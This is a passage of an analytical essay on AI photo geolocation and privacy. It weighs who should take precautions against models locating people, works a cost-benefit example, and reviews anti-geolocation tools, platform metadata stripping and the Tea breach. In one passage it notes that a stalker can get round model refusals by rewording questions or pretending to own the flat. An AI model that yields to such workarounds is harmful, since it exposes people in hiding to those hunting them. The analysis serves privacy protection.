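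Motive also matters. Shavell shows that if buyers can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one, firms gain nothing by making theirs safer, and without liability they take no care. The incentive is weaker still when the victim isn't a buyer. A chatbot's customers pay for useful answers, so each refusal to locate someone may annoy a customer, while the benefit goes to a stranger. Bad publicity gives developers some reason to act, but most exposures never become public.

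Liability gives companies a reason to be careful only if victims can prove who caused the harm. Suppose a stalker could have used any of five companies' models, each equally likely. Courts traditionally require a probability above 50%, so at 20% each, none of the companies would pay. Shavell describes an alternative in which each pays in proportion to the probability that it was responsible, here a fifth of the damages. This restores the incentive in theory, but the court must be able to estimate the probabilities, and the companies hold the chat records that could help. A duty to take specified precautions avoids this difficulty, because a regulator can check compliance without tracing any particular harm to its source.

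The accident model fits the last requirement, resistance to a deliberate adversary, worst because it assumes that the source of harm doesn't adapt to precautions. A stalker who gets no answer can reword the question, pretend to own the flat, or try another tool. P₁ in the formula must therefore be the probability of harm after the stalker has tried these workarounds. Tests that count how often a model refuses a question asked once will overstate the benefit. Precautions that destroy information, such as deleting coordinates from a file before anyone else receives it, have an advantage because rewording the question can't recover what was deleted.

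### Why not hold the searcher responsible?

On the simplest version of the test, the least-cost avoider is the man asking, because he could prevent the harm by doing nothing. Companies would not have to redesign their products, travellers would still get answers and the woman could still post her sunset. He would give up only the satisfaction of finding her. Economists sometimes call such satisfaction illicit and leave it out of the calculation. Shavell calls excluding it problematic, because society's welfare then no longer depends simply on how well off its members are. But even if his satisfaction counts, it would have to be enormous to outweigh her fear.

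The user also knows his own purpose, which everyone else has to guess. A commentary from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, makes a similar argument about a Senate bill that would hold AI providers liable when people use their tools to break securities law. It considers the user more likely to be the least-cost avoider, because legal advice about one known activity is usually cheaper than a programme that guards against every possible violation. It also argues that if providers were liable, plaintiffs would sue them for their money while the people directly responsible escaped.

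That argument is strong for users like brokerage firms, which have a registered address, a compliance department and a licence to lose. Some users who search for people's locations, such as police forces and investigation firms, are similar, and duties on them could work well. But a man who is hunting his former partner doesn't want advice on how to obey the law. He could easily avoid causing harm, but the chance that he will may be close to zero.

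The usual response to unwilling people is to deter them. In Shavell's analysis, if an offender has probability q of being caught, damages for a harm h must equal h/q for him to expect to pay for the full harm. If one stalker in 20 is caught and the harm is $50,000, damages would have to be $1 million. Few people have that much, and threatening to take money they don't have won't deter them. Prison can deter some people whom damages can't, which is one reason societies make stalking a crime, but the police must still identify the offender and prove what he did. In the Florida case, the man had described his plans to ChatGPT, and OpenAI reported him. A more discreet person would ask only where a picture was taken, and so might not be reported.

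Shavell notes that when the person who causes the harm can't pay or lacks information, it can make sense to hold a second party liable if that party has some control over the first. The standard example is an employer, who can train, supervise and dismiss employees. A model developer has less control over its customers, because it can decline a request or close an account but can't tell a customer what to do next.

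Designing a product against malice is also generally harder than designing it against mistakes, because malicious users adapt. People don't generally expect kitchen knife makers to prevent stabbings. That comparison fits the publisher of an open-weight model much better than a company that runs a hosted model. A knife maker never sees the knife again after selling it, whereas the company receives each photograph and question and produces the answer itself.

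The searcher's guilt therefore doesn't settle who else should act. He deserves the blame and the punishment, but the law can hold him fully responsible and still require others to take precautions that take little effort. Banks, for example, have to lock their vaults even though a robbery is entirely the robber's fault.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented to show how the test works and are not estimates. Suppose that people post ten million photographs in a year and that 100 of these lead to someone being exposed and harmed, at an average loss of $50,000. The expected harm is $5 million, or 50 cents per photograph. That alone makes bargaining hopeless, since negotiating with a developer would cost anyone at least 50 cents.

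Users could spend 30 seconds checking each photograph before posting it. At $20 an hour, this costs 16.7 cents per photograph, or $1.67 million in total. If it averts 20% of the harm, worth $1 million, the precaution costs more than it saves.

The platform could strip the metadata. Suppose this costs $1,000, because software does it automatically, and prevents the 30% of harms that depend on coordinates in the file. That would prevent $1.5 million of harm and leave $3.5 million.

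The developer could have its model refuse to locate people. A refusal can't stop someone from reading coordinates in a file, so it can prevent at most some of the remaining $3.5 million in harm. Suppose refusals prevent 60% of that, or $2.1 million, at a cost of $25,000 in lost legitimate answers.

| Precaution | Cost | Harm averted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds of user care per photograph | $1,670,000 | $1,000,000 | −$670,000 |
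| Stripping metadata | $1,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,499,000 |
| Refusals, after stripping | $25,000 | $2,100,000 | $2,075,000 |

Refusals bring the largest net gain, but stripping metadata brings the most per dollar spent, about $1,500 compared with $84 for refusals. The two measures stop different harms, so there is no need to choose between them. With both in place, 28 cases remain, which amount to $1.4 million in harm.

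User care fails the test because the risk per photograph is so low. It pays when

P × 20% × $50,000 > $0.167

which means when P is greater than 1 in 60,000. The average risk in the example is 1 in 100,000. But averages hide the people who are in most danger. Suppose that 1% of the photographs come from people whom somebody is trying to find, and that they account for half of the harms. Their risk is 50 in 100,000, or 1 in 2,000. For them, 30 seconds of care costs 16.7 cents and averts $5 of expected harm. They would be right to spend up to 15 minutes on a photograph if that was what it took. The same precaution is a waste of time for most people and a bargain for the woman on the balcony.

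More severe harm can also reverse the result. Posner reports that studies value an American life at about $4 million to $9 million, with a median of $7 million, based on how much money people want for accepting small risks of death. If one of the 100 harms were a killing valued at $7 million, the total would rise to $11.95 million. Care by every user would then avert $2.39 million in harm, which would be worth the cost. At the original level of harm, care would also be worth its cost if it took less than 18 seconds per photograph.

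The case for refusals depends on three uncertain figures. The first is the number of harms a year, which nobody has measured. If there were only one instead of 100, refusals would cost $25,000 and avert $21,000 of expected harm, so they would no longer be worthwhile. Stripping metadata would still be worthwhile, because it would avert $15,000 of expected harm for $1,000.

The second is the 60% of remaining harm that refusals stop, which must exclude searchers who get the answer from another model. If refusals stopped less than about 10%, careful posting by the high-risk group alone would bring a larger net gain. The third is the $25,000 cost of lost answers, which could represent 250,000 refused questions worth ten cents each. But if one refusal kept a rescuer from finding someone who then died, that death would outweigh everything the refusals saved.

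The result for metadata is much harder to overturn. At these prices, removing the coordinates is worth the cost if it prevents a single harm, although a new duty would add nothing on platforms that already do so.

### Is it fair to put the burden on victims?

The example suggests that people in danger should take more care than others, but many would find it unjust to make this a duty. The woman has already had to leave her home, and she would now have to check every picture or stop posting, while the man who made this necessary would give up nothing.

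Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, gives a principled version of this objection. He rejects the idea that accident law should serve the community's overall welfare, and proposes that victims have a right to compensation for harm from risks that are greater than, and different in kind from, those they impose in return. Two pilots flying near each other create similar risks, so neither can complain about the ordinary danger of a collision. Someone in a house under the flight path creates no danger for the pilot, and may claim compensation if the plane crashes into the house, however useful aviation is.

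The woman is like the person in the house, because her picture of a sunset puts neither the searcher nor the developer at risk. So on Fletcher's view, it doesn't matter whether the model's benefits to travellers exceed her loss. Even if she posted carelessly, that would hardly count against her, because she endangers only herself, and Fletcher denies compensation to careless victims because they endanger the other side.

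Fletcher's theory is less helpful in choosing among the companies. He separates the victim's right to recover from the question of who ought to pay, and would excuse someone who could not have known of the risk. Developers could hardly use that excuse now that their models' ability to locate photographs is public knowledge. But the platform and the developer both contribute to the risk, and the searcher contributes far more than either. Friends who photograph each other at dinner are a harder case. They impose much the same risk on one another, which he would treat as part of living together, but the consequences are far worse for a guest in hiding.

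Efficiency and fairness can also conflict when people differ in wealth. The example values everyone's time at $20 an hour and everyone's safety equally. A calculation based on what people would pay for protection would give more weight to the rich, who can pay more. Calabresi and Melamed treat the distribution of wealth as a reason, separate from efficiency, for giving an entitlement to one side. Someone who has just fled a shared home may have little money or time, which is a reason to protect her even if a company could show that her precautions cost less than its own.

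Telling people how to protect themselves is still worthwhile. A refuge worker who shows a new resident how to switch off geotags is helping her, and the resident should get that advice even though she shouldn't need it. The objection applies when her failure to follow it reduces what others owe her. Lawmakers could fund the advice and still bar a company from using a photograph she forgot to crop as a defence.

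Fairness to honest searchers also deserves some weight, since they pose no danger but would lose answers because of people who do. Their losses are usually small and spread across many people, though. In the example, a refusal costs an innocent user ten cents on average, while each victim loses $50,000.

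## What can people do for themselves, and how well does it work?

User hygiene, meaning the precautions that posters and subjects take themselves, ranges from changing one setting to running every picture through software that repaints parts of it. Most of these precautions affect only one or two of the three ways to find an address: coordinates in the file, clues in a single picture, and facts combined from many posts.

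### Simple precautions

Switching off geotags takes the least effort. It closes the metadata route for every later photograph, and the owner loses only the ability to search the library by place. *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that major platforms and operating systems have begun to remove coordinates by default, so switching off geotags matters less than it once did. It also leaves the other two routes open. *GeoCloak* tested 11 combinations of models and methods on photographs without famous landmarks, using the images alone, which is roughly the situation of someone who switches off geotags and does nothing else. On average, the combinations named the right city 41.2% of the time.

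The words posted with a picture can also help a model locate it. In *AI Knows Where You Are*, Wang, Shao and Kim (2025) gave models Korean street views with and without captions. Revealing captions made the guesses substantially more accurate, and having one affected accuracy more than the model's size or design did. People lose almost nothing by leaving out a phrase like "our new local".

Limiting the audience is the only simple precaution that affects all three routes, because someone who never receives a picture can't read its metadata, study it or combine it with others. A private account suits family pictures, but not a musician or a small shop that posts to reach the public. It can also fail if the former partner knows one of the followers or already follows the account under a false name.

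A delayed post still reveals where a photo was taken, but by the time anyone works it out, the poster has left. This is good protection for a holiday or an evening in a bar, and the only drawback is some lost spontaneity. It does nothing for a picture taken at home, since the woman on the balcony will still live there next month. It is also weak against someone who is tracking her habits, because she will probably return to a gym she visited last Tuesday.

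Cropping and blurring remove clues from the picture itself. They take a minute or two, but it is hard to know what to remove. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the most revealing detail is a small sign in Khmer, the script of Cambodia, which most viewers would overlook.

Blurring the text in a photo may not be enough to hide where it was taken. In *VEILLENS*, Jin, Li and Sun (2026) used software to find and blur the text in 500 street scenes from European cities. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 40.2% of the originals and 37.6% of the blurred versions within 500 metres of the true location. Altering a random tenth of the pixels worked better than blurring the text. The pictures came from a camera on a car, so many of the signs were probably small. Blurring a large, legible shop sign in a holiday photo may well help more.

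Removing the right detail can be very effective. In at least half of the cases where Wu and colleagues' software succeeded in hiding the city, it needed no more than two rounds of edits, and the edit that finally worked most often erased one object. Hiding the country typically took five rounds, because clues such as building style are spread over the whole picture. This is fairly good news for someone who only needs to hide a street, if they can tell which object to remove.

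### Software that misleads the model

One kind of protective software makes small changes to many of a picture's pixels while trying to keep the picture looking the same to people. A vision-language model works with numbers computed from the picture, and these changes can shift those numbers a lot.

GeoShield, which Liu, Jia and colleagues, in *GeoShield*, describe, first has a model write a description of the picture that leaves out anything geographical. It converts both the picture and the description into numbers and subtracts one from the other:

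geographic part ≈ picture − description

GeoShield then adjusts the pixels so that the picture's numbers move away from the geographic part and towards the description. It changes each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. It also looks for revealing objects, such as a television tower, and moves the picture's numbers away from those as well. Because the inner workings of commercial models aren't accessible, GeoShield does its calculations on three versions of CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text, and relies on the effect carrying over to the commercial models.

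The protection often worked. On 1,602 Google Street View pictures, it cut the share that GPT-4o placed within 1 km of the true location from 7.3% to 1.1%. The share fell from 4.9% to 0.1% for Claude 3.5, but only from 8.7% to 4.7% for Gemini 2.5. The protection also survived compression, which platforms often apply to uploaded pictures.

GeoShield has done worse in later tests by teams promoting their own tools. Jin and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro still located 25.2% of the protected street scenes to within 500 metres. Wu and colleagues had two people rate protected pictures next to the originals, without knowing which tool had produced them, and GeoShield averaged only 2.5 out of 5 for overall quality. Some of its pictures contained floating text or detached heads, although Liu and colleagues had judged the damage to be minor.

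In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to avoid such damage with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Their program turns a photograph partly into noise, then uses the model to rebuild it. At each step, it adjusts the result so that GeoCLIP, a public model that matches pictures with coordinates, would place it somewhere else, such as Australia. Penalties for rough surfaces and shifted edges keep the picture recognisable.

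The team tested it on five commercial models, none of which the program had used. The photographs were everyday ones taken in private spaces, with people in view. The share of photographs placed within 1 km of their true location fell from 19.1% to 2.3% for GPT-5 and from 19.4% to 2.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, and was below 5% for every model. The city was harder to hide, and between 18% and 46% of the guesses, depending on the model, were still within 25 km.

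The mean errors make the protection look better than it is. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mean error rose from 31 km to 343 km, but the median rose only from 18 km to 26 km. A few very inaccurate guesses account for most of the increase in the mean, while the typical guess still landed in or near the right city.

Three evaluators rated the protected pictures above 4.85 out of 5 for naturalness, although the method can spoil small text. Protecting each picture took about two minutes on a powerful graphics card, so someone posting a picture would probably need somebody else to run the method. Wang and colleagues suggest that platforms could. Someone trying to find the location can also run the picture through a standard noise-removal program, which removed much of the protection in a test with Claude Opus 4.5. The model placed 13% of a set of protected pictures within 1 km of their true location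 after this treatment, up from none. It placed 20% of the unprotected versions after the same treatment.

### Software that repaints the clues

The other approach is to change what the picture shows. GeoCloak has one model list the revealing details and guess the location, while another edits the details one at a time. The program undoes any edit that alters the main subject or changes the picture too much, and it stops when the first model guesses wrong. In one photograph from Rabat, it replaced a Moroccan number plate with a French one, failed twice to change a shop sign convincingly, and then swapped a Moroccan sofa for a European one. The first model then guessed Oran, in Algeria. If such edits are not enough, GeoCloak can add small pixel changes like GeoShield's.

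Across the 11 combinations, GeoCloak reduced the share of correctly named cities from 41.2% to 9.9%, compared with 19.7% for GeoShield. GeoCloak used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the clues, but the protection also held against stronger models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose success rate fell from 51.3% to 13.8%. When a searcher suspected tampering and told the models to ignore planted clues, the average success rate rose from 11.1% to 15.9%. The two raters gave GeoCloak's pictures 4.4 out of 5. Protecting a picture cost a median of 32 cents and took a median of 8.3 minutes.

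VeilLens, built by Jin and colleagues, gives the poster more control. The poster chooses how much to hide, for example anything more precise than the region. GPT-5 then lists the clues to the location, and the program highlights each one so that the poster can accept or reject the edit. The program repaints the accepted areas and checks the whole picture again. The table shows how often Gemini 3.1 Pro located the 500 street scenes after each treatment.

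| Treatment | Within 500 m | Within 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 74.4% |
| Blurred text | 37.6% | 70.0% |
| GeoShield | 25.2% | 49.8% |
| One request to GPT-Image-2 | 17.4% | 38.2% |
| VeilLens | 14.6% | 36.4% |

VeilLens also worked against three models that it had not used to find clues. For instance, the share of pictures that GPT-5.2 located to within 500 metres fell from 11.4% to 1.2%. VeilLens changed about a fifth of the pixels on average, and people who compared the pictures preferred the protected version for sharing in 71% of their answers.

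The fourth row of the table may matter most to ordinary people who post photos. Asking GPT-Image-2, a general image editor, just once to protect the location worked almost as well as using the specialised program. However, GPT-Image-2 redraws nearly the whole picture and doesn't show the user which clues it removed or altered.

### What protected pictures still give away

None of these tools makes a picture safe, and the risk grows with each picture posted. In Jin and colleagues' test, a protected street scene still had a 14.6% chance of being placed within 500 metres. If that rate applied to every protected street scene near someone's home, and the chances were independent, three pictures would give a 38% chance (1 − 0.854³) of at least one correct guess, close to the 40% for a single unprotected picture. Ten would give a 79% chance. The searcher would still have to tell the right guess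 from the wrong ones, but one who already knows which city the person lives in could discard many of the wrong ones. Posting fewer pictures from near home can therefore protect a person more than treating each one with software.

Wang and colleagues tested a version of this problem with sets of three photographs taken near one another. When GPT-5.4 combined Claude Opus 4.5's analyses of three protected pictures, the estimated location was within 25 km of the true one for 44% of the sets, compared with 88% without protection. In another test, the figure for single protected pictures was 27%. The software therefore still helped with sets, but it had treated all three pictures, and a real account probably also contains older, untreated ones.

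Repainting tools make a picture inaccurate, a drawback that ratings of image quality don't measure. A tenant who wants to document damp in a flat, or a witness who photographs a crash, can't use a picture in which a program has replaced the signs, though the change hardly matters in a photo of a sunset.

GeoCloak also needs the true location to check whether it has hidden it. If it runs on a company's models, the woman has to send that company both the original photograph and the place she wants to keep secret. A version built from open-weight models avoids this if she or an organisation she trusts can run it. On one set of pictures, 7.4% of guesses were correct with this version, compared with 4.0% with the main version and 24.1% without protection.

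### Protecting what one writes

Posts without pictures need different precautions. The oldest kind of text anonymiser deletes names, places and dates. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues found this ineffective because language models also use dialect, habits and passing remarks as clues. The same group later built a tool that works much as VeilLens does for pictures. One model guesses the writer's traits and identifies the phrases that revealed them, then a model rewrites those phrases, and the process repeats. The tool protected writers better than a commercial anonymiser and left the text more usable, but models could still guess some traits.

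In the experiments by Lermen and colleagues described earlier, removing names, links and account handles did little to protect people who had written a lot. The system still identified two thirds of the forum users in the first test. Saying less worked better, since people who had mentioned few of the same films under both accounts were much harder to match.

A tool that rewrites single phrases may also leave the writer's style intact, and Desai and colleagues showed that models can recognise some writers by style. Having a model rewrite the whole text might prevent that, but the writer would no longer sound like themselves. Many people find the facts harder to give up than the style. Someone who asks a forum about a clinic in their town can't leave out the town and still get a useful answer. Using separate accounts for separate subjects helps more, as long as the same anecdotes don't appear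 on more than one account.

### Do people know enough to protect themselves?

A duty of care on people who post pictures would assume that they can see the danger. Most people probably judge a picture by whether they could work out the place themselves, so they may honestly think that a picture of a tower and some hills "could be anywhere". Their own ability is a poor guide, though. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model's average error was 21 times smaller than that of people without special training.

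Jin and colleagues asked 25 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how aware they had been that AI can infer private information from photos. The average was 4.6. After seeing examples of what a model had inferred, they rated their surprise at 4.8 and the amount of location information in the original pictures at 5.4. So people who already had a general idea of the risk still underestimated it. The group was small, and because the program had highlighted the clues, the results don't show how many clues people would notice unaided.

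Thirteen of the 25 participants said they were willing to use the tool, rating their willingness at 6 or 7. Fewer would probably use it in practice. Grainge and colleagues point to earlier research on the "privacy paradox", the finding that people say they value privacy but disclose personal data freely and often fail to protect it. For photographs, ignorance and inconvenience seem at least as likely an explanation as the one some economists would give, that people don't value privacy very much. People can't weigh a risk they don't see, and few will wait eight minutes to post a photo. None of this evidence measures how many people have switched off geotags or made an account private, and lawmakers would need those figures before relying on people to do either.

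### Old posts and other people's photographs

Even careful, well-informed people can't protect pictures they've posted if others have already saved them, and those pictures become more revealing as models improve. The street scenes in Jin and colleagues' test come from a collection published in 2016. Gemini 2.5 Flash placed 15.8% of them within 500 metres of their true location, while its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, placed 41.6% of the same scenes within that distance.

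Protection weakens in the same way. Gemini 3 Flash located 14.4% of the pictures that VeilLens had treated, almost as many as the older version had located with no protection. Even the newest models in these tests, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, are older than the top two in Jiang and colleagues' ranking. Someone who treats a picture before posting it today therefore can't know how well the treatment will work in two years, and by then they won't be able to apply a stronger one to any copies already made.

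Deleting old posts still helps against someone who starts searching afterwards. The best ones to delete first are pictures that carry coordinates, since Jiang and colleagues found that a person's other photographs often reveal where a new one was taken. Somebody with 15 years of posts may need a weekend to do this and will lose posts they wanted to keep. Opening a new account under a new name is quicker, but the user must either give up their old followers or tell them about it, and then the person they are avoiding may also find out.

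Bystanders have fewer options, because whoever takes and posts the picture has to take the precautions. The friend who photographs the woman at her railing may not know that anyone is looking for her. He would also have to crop the picture, and he has no reason to spend 32 cents and eight minutes hiding an address that isn't his. She can ask friends not to post pictures of her, but each request reveals that she has something to hide, and she can't ask a stranger in a café whose picture includes her.

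A friend's post exposes her by linking her to a place, so removing either one helps. Friends who want to keep the view in the photo can leave her out of the frame and the caption. That is easier to explain than a list of geographical clues, and it doesn't depend on how well the next model recognizes places. It is less reliable if the former partner knows who her friends are, because he may guess whose balcony it is.

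Someone other than her or her friends may also have published pictures of her home, such as a letting agent who photographed every room for an advertisement before she moved in. If she later posts a picture of her cat on the windowsill, a searcher could match the window to one in the advertisement, as police can with Raven. She may be able to get the agent to take the advertisement down, but only if she knows it exists.

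### Who gains most from taking care

People who have moved away from someone dangerous gain the most from taking precautions, since their risk is probably far above the level that makes the effort worthwhile, which was 1 in 60,000 per photograph in the invented example. They should start with the easy precautions, which are removing coordinates, keeping the audience small, not posting pictures taken in or around their home, and talking to close friends about the risk. Software is useful for the occasional picture they really want to share, but it isn't a good reason to go back to posting pictures taken from the balcony.

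People who write under a pseudonym because an employer or government might punish them gain a great deal, mainly from keeping their accounts separate and leaving out biographical details. Someone whose stalker already has their address gains little from hiding it, but delaying posts can still keep the stalker from knowing where they are on a given evening. For most other people, switching off geotags is worth the few seconds it takes, but checking every picture probably isn't worth the effort.

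One person's caution can also protect others. The residents of a refuge share an address, so a photograph from its garden can reveal where all of them live, including those who never post anything. A refuge therefore has good reason to make a house rule about photographs instead of leaving the decision to each resident.

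## What do platforms prevent by stripping metadata, and what else could they do?

A platform can apply the same precaution to every photograph uploaded, whereas users have to remember to take it for each one. The most common precaution is metadata stripping, which deletes some or all of a photograph's metadata before anyone else can download it.

### What happens to the file

Platforms seldom show viewers the exact file a user uploaded. Their software makes smaller copies that load faster, and it can leave out the metadata or keep only certain fields. The coordinates are easy to single out because GPS data form a separate block inside the EXIF data, as GISuser's *Remove EXIF data from photos* (2026) explains. Besides latitude and longitude, the block has fields for altitude, time, speed and the direction the camera pointed. For a picture taken from a balcony, the direction and altitude might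 reveal the side of the building and perhaps the floor.

IPTC, which sets photo metadata standards for the news industry, tested about a dozen services in 2013, 2016 and 2019 (*Social Media Sites Photo Metadata Test Results 2019*, 2019). Its members uploaded an image with known values in many metadata fields to see which fields each service kept. In 2019, IPTC found that Facebook kept a few EXIF fields about who owned a picture and removed the rest.

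More recent checks suggest that the largest platforms still remove coordinates. According to ImgKey (2026), an anonymous website about image metadata, Facebook and Instagram did so by default in mid-2026. GoWin Tools' *Do Social Media Platforms Actually Strip Metadata?* (2026) describes an April test in which the company put a photograph from a Pixel 8 through seven services, including X, Reddit and Discord. It concluded that the usual advice that social media strips metadata is "mostly true" but that the gaps matter. GoWin has a reason to stress the gaps because it offers a metadata cleaner, and neither page is as authoritative as an official statement.

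A platform can strip the coordinates from the public copy of a photo and still keep them. According to *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), Facebook and Instagram store the metadata they remove in a separate database. Someone who broke into that database could look up locations without analysing any pictures. So stripping protects the woman on the balcony from people who view her post, but not from an intruder or a dishonest employee.

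Facebook also adds metadata to photos. *The FBMD Identifier in Facebook Photos* (2026) describes a string of characters that the platform writes into a caption-related field of each photograph. When a second person downloaded a picture and uploaded it again, the string stayed the same. The browser maker Brave repeated the test in July 2026 and found the string still there. The string identifies a picture rather than a location, but it could help link a pseudonymous Instagram account to a real-name Facebook account if the owner uses the same downloaded photo on both. Brave's desktop browser now deletes the string whenever someone saves or uploads an image.

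### Why some files arrive intact

Messaging apps handle the same photo differently depending on how the sender attaches it. WhatsApp compresses an ordinary photo, which normally removes the coordinates. If the sender attaches the photo as a document, perhaps to preserve its quality, WhatsApp sends the original file with its coordinates. Wild and Free Tools' *Does Facebook Remove EXIF Data?* describes a similar difference on Telegram and warns that Apple's iMessage doesn't reliably remove metadata. Guides disagree, however, about whether Telegram removes metadata from ordinary photos at all.

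A website can also strip location data from some sizes of a picture but not others. Robertson (2026), in *What happened to the WordPress Photo Directory GPS question?*, checked a photograph of a Porto train station that she had contributed to a free picture library. The three smaller downloads contained no GPS data, but the original did. People had asked about this in 2021. A contributor who checked only a smaller file would wrongly conclude that the library had removed the location.

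Smaller apps may not strip anything. *LLMs on support of privacy and security of mobile apps* (2025) describes an earlier study of 5,000 Android apps, in which 1,095 leaked at least one kind of sensitive photo metadata and 680, about one in seven, leaked GPS data. The developers may never have thought about EXIF fields, since their apps work equally well without them.

Many of these files end up on the open web. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined CommonPool, a large collection of web images for training AI models, and found about 102,000 images with GPS fields. In a random sample of 5,000 of them, 28.6% gave a precise location, and about 6% of those also included a full name. If the sample is representative, about 29,000 images in CommonPool contain a precise location, and about 1,700 of those also include a full name. The name may be the photographer's and the location may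 be a tourist sight, so not all of these images expose someone's home.

### The Tea breach

Tea is an American app on which women warn each other about men they have dated. To keep men out, it used to ask new members for a selfie and a photo of an identity document. On 25 July 2025, users of the message board 4chan found that they could open a database containing these pictures, as 404 Media's *Women Dating Safety App 'Tea' Breached, Users' IDs Posted to 4chan* first reported. *Official statement from Tea on their data leak*, by the programmer Willison, quotes the company's statement, which put the total at about 72,000 images, all from before February 2024. Some 13,000 were selfies and identity documents, and the other 59,000 came from posts, comments and direct messages.

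Within hours, somebody shared a map that supposedly showed where the women were. BBC's *My ex stalked me, so I joined a 'dating safety' app* describes two such maps with a total of 33,000 pins. A woman the BBC calls Sally, who had moved house because her former partner was stalking her, zoomed in on one and found her exact address. Although the pin didn't have her name on it, she went to live with people close to her.

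It is less certain than many retellings suggest that the pins came from coordinates in the photographs. Michigan Public's *Tea encouraged its users to spill. Then the app's data got leaked* (2025) says only that online trolls "claimed" to have used the metadata. The women's lawsuit uses the same word, as quoted in MLex's *Tea dating app sued over data breach in US lawsuit* (2025). *The New York Times* could not verify the locations, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tea app fallout worsens as leaked selfies used in rating site* (2025). The pins could also have come from the identity documents, since an American driving licence shows its holder's address.

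The evidence for the metadata explanation is better, though. Willison states that many of the photos contained EXIF locations. S2 Underground, a podcast, listed pins at an ammunition bunker in New Jersey and a maintenance site on a Florida airfield, neither of which would be the address on a driving licence. There were also more than twice as many pins as selfies and identity documents combined. If each pin represents one photo, most came from pictures in posts and messages, which people may have taken anywhere. So the maps probably used coordinates from the leaked files, but many pins may have been nowhere near a user's home.

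Tea said it had no evidence that anyone could link the photos to specific users within the app. But a former partner could recognise a woman from her selfie, and anyone with the file would also have had the place where she took it.

No AI model was involved, and Tea could easily have prevented the mapping. It needed to see a face and a document, but had no apparent use for the coordinates. If its app had deleted them on the phone before uploading the pictures, the leak would still have exposed the licences and the messages, but not where each picture was taken. The timing matters because stripping metadata only from the copies that other members see would not have protected the stored files, which the intruders took.

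### Clues that stripping leaves behind

Once a platform strips the metadata from a copy of a photo, no one can use that copy's metadata to find where the photo was taken. The tower and the hills in the balcony picture remain, however, along with everything in the woman's other posts.

Light Stalking's *Removing Exif Data Is No Longer Enough* reports that the security company McAfee tested models on 21,236 travel photographs, and the models could use only what the pictures showed. Qwen3 VL 30B, which anyone can download, named the right city and country for 91% of the photographs. Travel photographs probably include many famous sights, so the 41% average in the GeoCloak tests, which left out famous landmarks, is a better guide to an ordinary post.

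### Measures against the other routes

A platform's strongest protection against visible clues is to show the picture to fewer people. Making accounts private by default also protects people who never open the settings. TikTok did this for users aged 13 to 15 in 2021, and Instagram has a similar rule for teenagers. These examples show that large platforms can make the change, but not how many addresses it has kept hidden. Extending the default to adults would reduce a platform's public content. A narrower rule might be easier to accept, such as letting only friends see pictures that seem to show a home, unless the poster chooses otherwise.

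Before a revealing picture goes public, a platform could warn the poster and leave the choice to them. The warning could point out the clue and offer to crop it, limit the audience or wait. *Raising Awareness of Location Information Vulnerabilities in Social Media Photos using LLMs* (2025) is about using language models for such warnings. The small study of VeilLens described earlier also suggests that people learn something from seeing the clues. Neither was a trial on a large platform. It is unclear how people would respond after seeing the warning a hundred times, though many would presumably dismiss it without reading it.

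The invented example of ten million photographs allows a rough estimate of what warnings would cost. After stripping, 70 harms remain, costing $3.5 million. If every picture triggered a warning that took two seconds to read, the lost time would cost about $111,000, so the warnings would have to prevent three of the 70 harms to be worthwhile. Finding the clues could cost much more. GeoTrace, the careful method that Shi and colleagues built, costs up to 20 cents a picture, or $2 million in total. Asking a cheap model one question about each picture would cost far less but miss more clues.

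Protective edits, which repaint or disguise the clues, are harder to justify for every picture. GeoCloak cost 32 cents a picture, so editing all ten million would cost $3.2 million. Even if the edits prevented three quarters of the remaining harm, they would save only $2.6 million. People whom somebody is trying to find account for 1% of the pictures and half of the harm. Editing only their pictures would cost $32,000 and could save about $1.3 million.

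The platform doesn't know which users are in hiding, and keeping a list of them would be dangerous. But it could offer the edits to anyone who has just blocked an account or made their own account private. It should also ask before changing a picture, since some people need an accurate one.

A "post later" button would take little work by comparison. Similarly, in 2022 X, then called Twitter, banned posts that reveal another person's live location but allowed them after a delay. Delaying a post doesn't help hide where someone lives.

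Limits on scraping, the automated copying of many pages, hinder people who need to search many accounts to find someone. Lermen and colleagues could match LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts only because they had a large collection of posts to search. Without bulk access, a stalker who knows a woman's name would find it much harder to discover her pseudonym. The limits hardly affect a former partner who already follows her account, because he can save her pictures one at a time.

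Limits also have a poor record against determined companies. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, built its database by copying billions of pictures from social networks and other sites, although several of the networks forbade this. Stricter technical barriers might work better, but they would also block academics and journalists who study the platforms. Nor would they remove copies that already exist, such as the pictures in CommonPool.

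As a last resort, platforms can remove an address after someone has posted it. In 2022 Meta agreed to stop allowing private home addresses merely because they were already public elsewhere. Software can recognise a typed address fairly easily, so enforcing this kind of rule takes less work than finding clues in pictures. But removal can come too late, as it did with the Tea maps. Google deleted them for breaking its harassment rules only after the BBC had pointed them out, and by then people had shared them widely. Removal also can't help when a chatbot gives someone an address in a private conversation, because there is no post to remove.

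### When the platform itself reveals the location

Removing a photo's metadata may not be enough to hide a user's location, because platforms collect and use location for their own purposes. They invite people to tag restaurants and events, and some show the region a user is posting from. Platforms that sell local advertising also need to estimate where their users are, and they can do this from an IP address even if the user has never allowed the app to read the phone's GPS.

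Other companies may receive this information. In March 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the dating site OkCupid of sharing users' personal information with a third party after promising to protect it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). The proposed settlement prohibits OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they collect and disclose data such as photos and locations. As reported, this rule wouldn't stop a company from sharing locations if it said so openly.

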